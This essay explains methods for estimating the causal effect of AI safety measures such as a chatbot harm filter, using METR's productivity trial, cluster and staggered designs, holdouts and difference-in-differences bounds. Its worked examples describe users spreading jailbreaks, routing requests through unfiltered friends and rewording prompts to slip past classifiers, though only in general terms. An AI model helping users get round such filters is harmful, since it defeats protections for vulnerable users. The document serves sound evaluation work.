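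By then many developers had come to depend on AI, and more of them refused to join the trial because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Withholding tasks can shrink the estimate of how much time AI saves. Suppose 100 tasks each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for 50 of them but makes no difference to the rest. If developers submit all 100, the estimated time saving will be 25%. If they withhold 40 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the estimate will be only about 8%, which is correct for the 60 tasks in the trial but much too low for all 100.

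Some developers also failed to complete some of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI, and one completed none. This is more serious because it makes the two groups of tasks differ even among those submitted. If developers gave up on the slowest tasks, the ones they finished would make work without AI look faster than it is.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so adaptation to AI was probably not the only reason some people didn't take part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

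TFD's outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gives a rough idea of the possible bias. It found an overall speedup of 6%, with 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% for the others. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that AI helped the missing ones about as much as it helped those with the biggest gains in the data. This raised the estimate to 20%. TFD says this isn't a true correction, since nobody has data on the missing tasks. METR's 30% to 50% is also the share of developers who withheld at least one task, so it is a poor guide to how many tasks were missing.

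In a trial of a filter, the users who most want what it blocks are presumably the most likely to leave. If they abandon their filtered accounts and the company counts only active users, the filter will look better than it is. Analysts can keep the groups comparable by counting every account in its original group, including those that become inactive, but they will still miss any harm that the people who left cause on another chatbot.

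METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials that randomise developers instead of tasks. Randomising developers would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, but more of them would refuse to join, since half would have to work entirely without AI. In May, METR (2026) published a survey on AI use and described surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence.

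### When subjects expect the government to use the results

Even if everyone stays in a trial, their behaviour may depend on what they expect to happen afterwards. Chemla and Hennessy (2020), in *Rational expectations and the paradox of policy-relevant natural experiments*, argue that an experiment can lose its value because a government plans to act on its results. Their argument is about behaviour during the experiment, unlike Lucas's critique, which was about behaviour after a policy changes.

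In one of their examples, a government randomly gives half of all firms a tax rate of 21% and the other half a rate of 40.5%, for an expected 6.7 years. It will then set one permanent rate for everyone, choosing 21% if investment responds strongly enough to taxes. No firm is big enough to affect the result, so none has a reason to mislead the government. But equipment lasts for years, so a firm deciding whether to buy some has to guess which permanent rate the government will choose.

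Suppose an industry's true responsiveness is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. An analyst who assumes firms are sure taxes will be low after the experiment will estimate responsiveness at about 0.4. The estimate is wrong because firms are actually unsure, and their doubts reduce investment in the two groups by different amounts.

Chemla and Hennessy show that a doubt shared by both groups cancels out only under special conditions when the analyst subtracts one group's result from the other's. Suppose a machine is worth 10 to a low-tax firm and 7 to a high-tax firm if both are sure of low taxes later, and doubt about later taxes lowers each value by 2. The gap in value stays at 3, so the gap in investment also stays the same if investment is proportional to value. But if investment is the square of value, the gap in investment falls from 100 − 49 = 51 to 64 − 25 = 39. In their model, the doubt is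 guaranteed to cancel only if the cost of adjusting investment is quadratic, there are no fixed costs, and firms can sell equipment for what they paid.

When a whole economy gets the experimental policy at once, even the direction of the effect can be misleading. In another example, the government temporarily cuts the tax rate from 27.5% to 21%, and some firms invest less. This is because the cut brings forward a decision that could raise the rate to 40.5%, and firms in industries that respond weakly to taxes think a rise is likely.

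Firms also differ in what they expect. A firm that knows its industry responds strongly to taxes will think the evidence is more likely to persuade the government to keep taxes low. Analysts therefore can't correct the estimate by assuming that all firms expect the same thing. They also can't work out what each industry expects without already knowing the responsiveness they are trying to measure.

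The bias disappears if the government can't change the policy afterwards or ignores the evidence. It is small if people care little about the future, the evidence will affect policy only much later, or the policy can't change by much. Chemla and Hennessy point out that experiments that meet these conditions tend to be less useful to society. Their results assume that people understand how the government will use the evidence. They admit that people may not understand this, but argue that a method that depends on fooling its subjects can't stay credible for long.

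Governments sometimes act on the results of experiments. *The Paradox of Policy-Relevant RCTs and Natural Experiments* (Chemla and Hennessy, 2016) describes how the US Securities and Exchange Commission lifted a restriction on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) for a third of the shares in a large index. It later used the results to justify lifting the restriction more widely. Traders could have anticipated the wider change during the experiment.

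The argument probably matters little for an unannounced filter on a random set of accounts. Someone who wants an answer today gains nothing by considering next year's policy, except perhaps when deciding whether to learn to write jailbreaks. It matters more for a legal duty that a regulator tries out on some companies for six months. A company that expects the duty to become permanent may build a proper safety system, while one that expects it to lapse may hire a few temporary moderators. Large AI companies could also try to influence the trial's result, a motive that Chemla and Hennessy's model excludes.

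### Randomising whole groups

If users affect one another, an evaluator can randomise groups of users instead of single accounts. Suppose a chatbot's users live in many separate towns. Without a filter, every 1,000 accounts give rise to 100 harmful answers a week. When a share s of a town's accounts have the filter, the weekly numbers per 1,000 accounts are

filtered accounts: 40 + 20s

unfiltered accounts: 100 + 40s.

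The first number rises with s because people share more tricks when more of them face the filter. The second rises because people who face the filter ask friends who don't to send requests for them.

| Share filtered | Filtered accounts | Unfiltered accounts | Gap | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 100 | none | 100 |
| 1% | 40.2 | 100.4 | −60.2 | 99.8 |
| 50% | 50 | 120 | −70 | 85 |
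| 99% | 59.8 | 139.6 | −79.8 | 60.6 |
| 100% | 60 | none | none | 60 |

Giving everyone the filter prevents 40 harmful answers, but no trial that randomises accounts within a town would give that figure. With half of the accounts filtered, the difference between filtered and unfiltered accounts is 70. A pilot on 1% of accounts gives about 60, because it removes most of the displacement but also leaves out the sharing of tricks.

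If the company instead filters every account in some randomly chosen towns and none in the others, it will find 60 in the filtered towns and 100 in the others. The difference is −40, the right answer. Randomising accounts can't easily reproduce this comparison, because few people end up with all or none of the people around them treated, as *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) explains. If a coin flip decides whether each account gets the filter, someone with 20 friends has about a one-in-a-million chance that all of them get it.

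A trial in Bradford, England, randomises whole school year groups to test a limit on social media, according to the Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world’s first major trial*. Pupils in the treated groups get an app that imposes a daily time budget and a night-time curfew. Randomising by year group makes sense if a teenager's evening depends on whether their friends are online too, though some pupils will have friends or siblings in other years.

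### Varying the share treated

Comparing filtered with unfiltered towns gives the total effect but doesn't show how much of it comes from spillovers. To measure those, the company can also filter half of the accounts in some towns. Unfiltered accounts there receive 120 harmful answers, compared with 100 in towns without any filter, so displacement adds 20. Filtered accounts receive 50, compared with 60 where everyone has the filter, so wider sharing of tricks adds 10. Overall, filtering the first half of a town's accounts prevents 15 harmful answers, and filtering the second half prevents another 25.

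*Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) credits the economist Tomas Philipson with proposing this kind of two-stage randomisation in 2000. It provides extra information, but *Causal clustering* (2023) finds that mixed groups increase the bias in estimates of the effect of treating everyone, because people in the same group no longer all have the same treatment. If a regulator only wants to know that effect, treating whole towns is better.

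A company may also have few groups to work with. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) develops tests for this situation. In its simplest example, 60% of members are treated in two groups and 20% in two others. The test looks only at untreated people and reassigns the labels "60%" and "20%" among the four groups in every possible way. If there is no spillover, the labels make no difference to these people, so the real arrangement should not stand out from the others. But there are only six possible arrangements, so even the most striking result would occur by chance one time in six. With eight groups there are 70 arrangements, and that chance falls to one in 70.

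Liu and colleagues applied their tests to an experiment in Malawi that offered cash to different proportions of schoolgirls in different areas. They could not reject any of the restrictions on spillovers they tested among girls who didn't get the cash. There may have been little spillover, or too few areas to detect it.

All these designs assume that nothing spills over from one group to another. That is reasonable for villages far apart, but a jailbreak posted online reaches every town at once. A company could randomise countries or languages instead, which would contain more of the spillover but leave fewer groups to compare. If a filter on one chatbot sends users to a rival's, even randomising whole countries isn't enough unless someone also measures harm involving the rival's chatbot.

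### Long-running holdouts

A holdout is a randomly chosen group that goes without a measure after everyone else has it. Comparing the two groups over time can show whether the effect lasts. Suppose that a year after the filter's launch, weekly harmful answers have risen from 60 to 75 in the filtered towns, because tricks for getting around the filter have spread, and fallen from 100 to 90 in the holdout towns, because the underlying model has improved. The filter now prevents 15 harmful answers a week. Comparing the filtered towns with the 100 from before the launch would wrongly give 25.

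In this example, the holdout has to consist of whole towns. If the company holds out a random 1% of the accounts in every town, friends of the people held out will send them requests, and the filter will at first seem to prevent 80 harmful answers a week, twice the true effect. This happens even though almost everyone has the filter.

Effects that build up over time are another reason to keep a holdout for longer than a few weeks. Wang (2021), in *Causal Inference under Temporal and Spatial Interference*, simulates treatments whose effects persist from one period to the next, shrinking to 60% each time. After three periods of treatment, the total effect is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96 times the effect of a single period. If each period were a week, a one-week trial would miss about half of the effect that a three-week trial would find.

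Meta already uses holdouts on its social media platforms. It exempts a small share of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement to measure the effect of its safety work. This can show what happens when a particular post stays up, but not what people would post if Meta stopped enforcing its rules, because people whose posts are exempted still expect Meta to remove such content.

Retraining can also contaminate a holdout. If an AI company trains a new model on conversations from filtered accounts and gives it to everyone, the filter indirectly changes the model that the holdout uses. The company could keep the old model for the holdout, but then the comparison would include the effects of every other improvement in the new one.

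### The cost of withholding a safety measure

A holdout exposes people to harm that the company thinks it could prevent. In the original example, holding out towns with 10,000 accounts for a year would allow 40 × 10 × 52 = 20,800 extra harmful answers. This may be acceptable if nobody knows whether the filter works and the harm is mild. It is much harder to defend if the filter blocks instructions for suicide and earlier tests suggest that it works.

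Secrecy makes the ethical problem worse. Users who aren't told that they have no filter can't avoid the risk, but telling them may attract people who want harmful answers. Chemla and Hennessy raise a similar concern about hiding an experiment's link to policy. They suggest that a government might instead promise to exempt participants from the policy that the experiment informs, or rely on evidence from another country or an earlier period. Such evidence would be less contaminated by expectations but less relevant.

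A company can often reduce the harm by randomising when people get a measure instead of whether they get it. If it introduces the filter in ten more randomly chosen towns each week, the towns still waiting serve as a comparison and nobody goes without for long. But once every town has the filter, no comparison group remains, so the design can't show whether the effect lasts. The comparison also relies on people not changing their behaviour before the filter reaches them. The company can instead compare two versions of the filter that both seem safe enough. This can show which version is better, but not how much good either does.

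Some measures do not allow a trial. If a law requires every company to check ages from 1 January, a company that exempts a random tenth of its accounts breaks that law. The legislature would have to write a trial or a staggered start into the law.

Very rare harms are difficult to study in any trial. Suppose a measure halves a harm that affects one account in 100,000 each year. With a million accounts in each group, we would expect ten cases a year without the measure and five with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A much larger trial would give a clearer answer, but it would leave many more people unprotected.

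## What can be concluded when no experiment is possible?

If nobody can randomise a safety measure, evaluators can often still show that its effect lies within some range. To do this, they need a group that went without the measure for a while and some idea of how misleading a comparison with that group might be.

### Staggered releases

A company that releases a change in one country before another unintentionally creates such a group. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used a gap of this kind on the petition website Change.org, which in 2023 added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The tool is not a safety measure, but the same study design would work for a filter.

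The United States, Great Britain and Canada got the full tool on 2 October 2023, eleven weeks before Australia. The researchers compared the weeks from that date to 15 December with the 65 weeks before Change.org began testing the tool. They left out the 26 weeks in between, when an unknown share of users had access to experimental versions. They subtracted Australia's change from the change in the other three countries.

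The tool lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, from 110, and made petitions more alike. Independent raters judged a sample of those written with access to be more persuasive, so someone judging the tool by the quality of the text would have expected it to succeed. But the share of petitions that drew a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3. The tool may have had no effect or done some harm, but if the parallel trends assumption holds, it probably didn't raise the share by more than about 1.3 points.

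Corpus and colleagues checked the result in several ways. Trends in Australia and the other countries did not differ significantly before the release, and the researchers found no significant effect when they pretended the release had happened a year earlier. A synthetic control that added New Zealand and India gave similar results, although neither country's trend had matched those of the early countries closely enough for it to serve as a comparison alone.

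The main weakness is that the comparison rests on one country. Australia held a national referendum two weeks into the period, for example, and this could have changed which petitions people wrote or signed. The researchers did find that the share of petitions about government stayed level relative to Australia's. But their main error bars treat months, not countries, as the independent units, so they don't allow for a shock that hits only Australia. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they treated countries as the units, but they warn that four countries are too few for this to be reliable.

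The estimate is also the effect of access to this tool when people already had others. In the last week, a classifier flagged 67.9% of petitions in the three early countries as written with AI, compared with 27.7% in Australia, where people could still use a general chatbot.

Analysts face a different problem if they continue the comparison after the late country gets the measure. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, explain that the standard regression then also compares newly treated units with units that have had the treatment for some time. If the effect changes over time, the estimate can even have the wrong sign. Suppose two countries would each have 100 harmful answers a week without a filter. In the first country, the filter prevents 20 a week in its first month and 60 in its second, as the developer improves it. The second country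 gets the original version in that second month, and it prevents 20 a week. Weekly harmful answers fall by 40 in the first country and by 20 in the second, so using the first as the comparison gives −20 − (−40) = +20, as if the filter had increased harm. Corpus and colleagues avoided this problem by ending their analysis before Australia got the tool.

### When people know the date

Staggered releases are harder to interpret if people know when the change is coming. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, shows that

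true effect = difference-in-differences estimate + anticipation effect − difference in trends.

The anticipation effect is the change the measure causes in the last period before it starts. The difference in trends is how much more the treated group would have changed than the comparison group if there had been no measure.

Suppose chatbot A gives 1,000 harmful answers a week and its developer announces a filter a month ahead. In the last week before the filter starts, users rush to get what they want, and the count rises to 1,200. With the filter it drops to 400, while chatbot B stays at 1,000 throughout. The difference-in-differences estimate of the filter's effect is −800. The anticipation effect is +200, so the true effect is −600. If the developer had instead tightened the model early, so that the last week's count was 900, the estimate would be −500, the anticipation effect −100 and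 the true effect still −600.

Using a week before the announcement as the baseline gives −600 in both cases. This baseline works only if we know when people first heard about the filter and if trends were parallel over a longer period.

A harder problem is that the rise to 1,200 may have had nothing to do with the announcement. If harm at A had started growing by 200 a week, it would have reached 1,400 without the filter, so the filter would have prevented 1,000 harmful answers. The records from before the launch would look the same in either case. Fenaroli therefore allows for both assumptions being wrong at once and works out which combinations of errors would overturn a conclusion.

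One of Fenaroli's examples is Medicare Part D, which gave older Americans insurance for prescription drugs. They had two years' notice and a reason to put off buying medicines until the coverage began. Delayed purchases would have lowered spending beforehand and exaggerated the later rise. Once she allows for this delay, a smaller break in trends would overturn the conclusion that spending rose, but the conclusion still holds with a break as large as the biggest one before the programme.

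Her formula assumes that nobody in the comparison group anticipates getting the measure. That is doubtful in a staggered release if users in the late countries know they are next. If they rush to get harmful answers before a filter arrives, and the number of those answers rises by 100, the filter will seem to have prevented 100 more than it did. Anticipation was probably a small problem on Change.org, because few people would delay a petition to wait for a writing tool.

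### Bounds on displacement

Evaluators who can't measure displacement can still calculate what different amounts of it would imply. Suppose a filter removes 600 harmful exchanges a week from one product, and between 0% and 70% of them reappear elsewhere. The total effect is −600 × (1 − d), where d is the displaced share, so it lies between −600 and −180. The filter reduces total harm throughout this range, and the benefit would disappear only if d reached 100%.

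Better information about where users go would narrow this range. Another year of logs from the same product would not, because the range is not a margin of error.

A regulator may want more than a benefit above zero. Suppose the filter blocks so many harmless requests that it is worth keeping only if it prevents at least 300 harmful exchanges a week. That requires a displaced share of 50% or less. Since the true share could be above or below 50%, the evidence doesn't settle whether to keep the filter.

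The upper limit of 70% needs a justification. In the panel study of age-verification laws, about half of the hours that restricted sites lost moved to other sites, but switching between chatbots may be easier. The limit also has to apply to harm, not requests. If the other product's answers each do twice as much harm, the benefit is gone once half of the requests move there.

Bounds can also make a contaminated comparison useful. For example, an analyst may have only a difference-in-differences estimate of −900, from a comparison with the product that the displaced users moved to. The estimate equals the in-scope effect times (1 + d), so the total effect is −900 × (1 − d)/(1 + d). If d is between 0% and 70%, the total effect is between −900 and −159, a wide range, but one in which the filter always reduced harm.

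### How large a break would overturn the result?

Researchers usually test the parallel trends assumption by checking whether outcomes in the two groups moved together before the measure, but Roth and colleagues point out that these tests often miss differences large enough to matter. Passing one therefore doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, instead ask how badly the parallel trends assumption would have to fail before the measure might have had no effect. They compare how much the outcome changed in each group between neighbouring periods before the measure, and take the largest difference. They then assume that, without the measure, no such difference in the later periods would have been more than M times as large. Setting M to 0 gives parallel trends, and setting it to 1 allows later differences up to the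 size of the largest earlier one. The breakdown value is the smallest M at which the range of possible effects includes zero.

Suppose the largest gap before a filter's launch was 100 harmful answers, and the estimate for the first week is −600. If we ignore random error, which the full method also handles, the true effect is between −700 and −500 when M is 1. The range reaches zero when M is 6, so the breakdown value is 6. But the groups can drift further apart every week, so if the estimate is still −600 in the sixth week, the range already reaches zero when M is 1. Conclusions about later weeks, when users have had time to adapt, are therefore the most fragile.

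Rambachan and Roth's example is a French tax cut. In July 2009 France lowered the value-added tax on sit-down restaurants from 19.6% to 5.5%, and an earlier study found that their profits rose compared with those of other service firms. With M at 1, the interval for 2009 runs from a rise of about 7% to one of about 36%, and the breakdown value is around 2. Whether that is reassuring depends on what else affected restaurants that year. France was in a recession, which may have hit them unusually hard. For the average over the four years after the cut, the interval already includes zero when M is 1.

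Other results are much weaker. *High Volume Low Complexity Surgical Hubs in England* (2026), which studies whether the hubs make doctors more productive, reports a breakdown value of about 0.06. A break from parallel trends just over 6% as large as the worst one before treatment would overturn its main result, and a test had already rejected parallel trends in the pre-treatment period.

Basing the limit on the largest gap also gives one unusual week a lot of influence. If nine weekly gaps were 20 and one was 100, the limit at M = 1 is 100, though the average gap was 28. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) offers a more general method that can use the average gap or another weighting instead of the largest gap.

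When two groups have been drifting apart steadily, it makes more sense to assume the drift continues and limit how sharply its rate can change. Rambachan and Roth do this for a study of US laws that made school districts bargain with teachers' unions. The original estimate implied that the laws had reduced later employment among women who were students at the time. But women's employment already seemed to be declining before the laws, and assuming that decline continued at a nearly constant rate makes the estimated effect positive. Similarly, a chatbot filter could look effective if abusers were already leaving before it was introduced.

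None of these methods can put a limit on displacement. Nobody could leave because of the filter before it existed, so the earlier gaps can't show how many users would. The bound on the in-scope effect therefore has to be combined with a separate bound on displacement. If displaced users don't reach the comparison group, the in-scope effect is between −700 and −500, and up to 70% of the harm removed reappears elsewhere, then the total effect is between −700 and −150.

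### When the covariates respond too

Evaluators often try to make a comparison fairer by adjusting for covariates, which are other recorded variables such as the number of active users. This can go wrong if the measure changes the covariates. *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (Schaffe-Odeleye, Takanashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mask mandate. The weather may affect both infections and the date of the mandate, and an evaluator can adjust for it because the mandate doesn't change it. But the mandate may change how much people move around, in which case adjusting for movement after the mandate began would remove part of the effect that the evaluator wants to measure.

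The simplest solution is to adjust only for variables recorded before the measure began, as Schaffe-Odeleye and colleagues do in their own analyses. This works if there was a single decision, but it isn't enough if staff keep changing a filter in response to events that the filter has influenced.

Suppose a chatbot operates in 200 similar cities, and in week 1 its filter is on in a random half of them. Where the filter is off, more harmful requests succeed and people boast about how they did it, so a jailbreak spreads in 75 of the 100 unfiltered cities but only 25 of the 100 filtered ones. In week 2, staff turn the filter on in 80% of the cities where a jailbreak has spread and 20% of the others. Each city then has 100 harmful answers that week, plus 40 if a jailbreak has spread there and minus 20 if the filter is on. The table shows the number of harmful answers per city in week 2 for cities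 that had the filter on in both weeks or in neither.

| Jailbreak spread? | Filter both weeks | Filter neither week |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20 cities, 120 each | 15 cities, 140 each |
| No | 15 cities, 80 each | 20 cities, 100 each |

If every city had the filter in both weeks, a quarter would get the jailbreak and the average would be 90. If none had it in either week, three-quarters would get the jailbreak and the average would be 130, so the true effect is −40. Comparing the two columns directly gives about 103 − 117 = −14, which understates the effect because staff sent the filter to the cities with the worst problems. Comparing only cities in the same row gives −20, which leaves out the harm the first week's filter prevented by keeping jailbreaks from spreading.

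Schaffe-Odeleye and colleagues list three alternatives that can recover the right answer. In g-computation, the analyst predicts events in the order they happen, first estimating how often a jailbreak would spread under each plan, then averaging the harm weighted by those estimates. The average harm is 0.25 × 120 + 0.75 × 80 = 90 with the filter on throughout, and 0.75 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = 130 with it off.

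A marginal structural model reaches the same result by giving more weight to cities where the staff's decision was unusual. A city with a jailbreak had an 80% chance of getting the filter in week 2, so each such city that got it counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 cities. A city without a jailbreak had a 20% chance, so each one that got the filter counts as 5. The 20 and 15 cities in the first column then count as 25 and 75, and their weighted average is 90. The same weighting gives 130 for the second column. With more weeks of data, the analyst would use the weights to fit an equation for how average harm depends on which weeks a city had the filter.

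The third alternative is to model the joint system explicitly. The analyst writes one equation for how jailbreaks spread and another for harm, includes the filter in both, and simulates the system with the filter on and off.

The first two methods require records of everything important that influenced both the staff's decisions and the harm. They also fail if staff always filter cities with a jailbreak, because there are then no unfiltered cities with a jailbreak to compare them with. A joint model can include an influence that nobody recorded, but its answer depends more heavily on whether its equations are right.

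### When an effect fades

Estimating an effect week by week can reveal adaptation that an average would hide. If a filter prevents fewer harmful answers each week, for example, users may be learning to get around it. Schaffe-Odeleye and colleagues therefore define the effect as a path, which gives the difference between harm with and without the measure at each point in time.

The case is stronger if other records show people adapting at the right time. Kreitmeir and Raschky found in their later paper that searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day after Italy banned ChatGPT and returned to normal over the next three. That timing fits the brief drop in software releases they reported in their first paper, though that drop was a fragile result.

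The ban also shows how hard it is to measure an effect before people start adapting. Bonabi and colleagues ran a version of their analysis on just the first week of the ban, to limit the influence of people who got around it. But if the search for ways around the ban peaked on the first working day, even that week includes a lot of adaptation.

An effect can also fade for other reasons. When Corpus and colleagues extended their analysis to the end of December, the gap in writing style between Australia and the other countries narrowed because Australians had got the tool too, not because writers in the countries that got it earlier had changed their behaviour.

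An effect can also shrink because there is less harm to prevent. Suppose a popular jailbreak would cause 1,000 harmful answers a week without a filter, and the filter blocks half of them. If the jailbreak becomes less popular and would cause only 400 a week, the filter prevents 200 harmful answers instead of 500, although nobody has learned to evade it. Comparing percentages would help here, since the filter still blocks half.

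To tell these explanations apart, a company could check whether users increasingly reword a request after a refusal, or whether the filter still works as well on new users as it did at launch. A steady effect doesn't rule out adaptation. Users may be finding new tricks as fast as the developer blocks old ones, or their new wording may be getting past the classifier used to count harm.

### What a careful claim should state

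The claim "the filter reduced harm" is too vague to check. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) shows how to define an incident count more precisely. One of its questions is how many times a year, in conversations where US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. This specifies the population, the outcome and the period.

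Even with a precise question, the trend in incident counts may not be meaningful. A language model searching the OECD's AI incident monitor found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Chatbots may have become more dangerous, but more people may also have turned to them for support, and more journalists may have been looking for such cases. In another database, the matches for 2025 included six individual cases but also three safety tests and three composite accounts.

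A claim about a measure's effect should also state which responses the estimate includes. For the filter in the example above, a careful version might read:

In the first week after its launch, the filter reduced harmful answers to users of chatbot A by 500 to 700. If up to 70% of that harm moved to other chatbots, harmful answers across all chatbots fell by 150 to 700. These figures include the effects of users rewording their requests, except where the new wording got past the classifier. They assume that, without the filter, A and the comparison group would have diverged by no more than they had before the launch.

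Someone who thinks that 90% of the harm moved elsewhere can work out from this that the total fall was only 50 to 70.

Finally, a claim should list the events that would require a new estimate of the effect. Change.org briefly switched its writing tool to a different language model in mid-2024, and petitions became noticeably shorter. The figure of 54 extra words was still correct for late 2023 but no longer described the tool in use. For a filter, the events might include a new version of the underlying model, a change to the blocking threshold, or the release of a program that rewords requests automatically. Tests of invariance can sometimes detect such a change from the data, but only after enough time under the new conditions. It is safer to list the events when publishing the estimate, before anyone has an interest in arguing that a particular one doesn't count.
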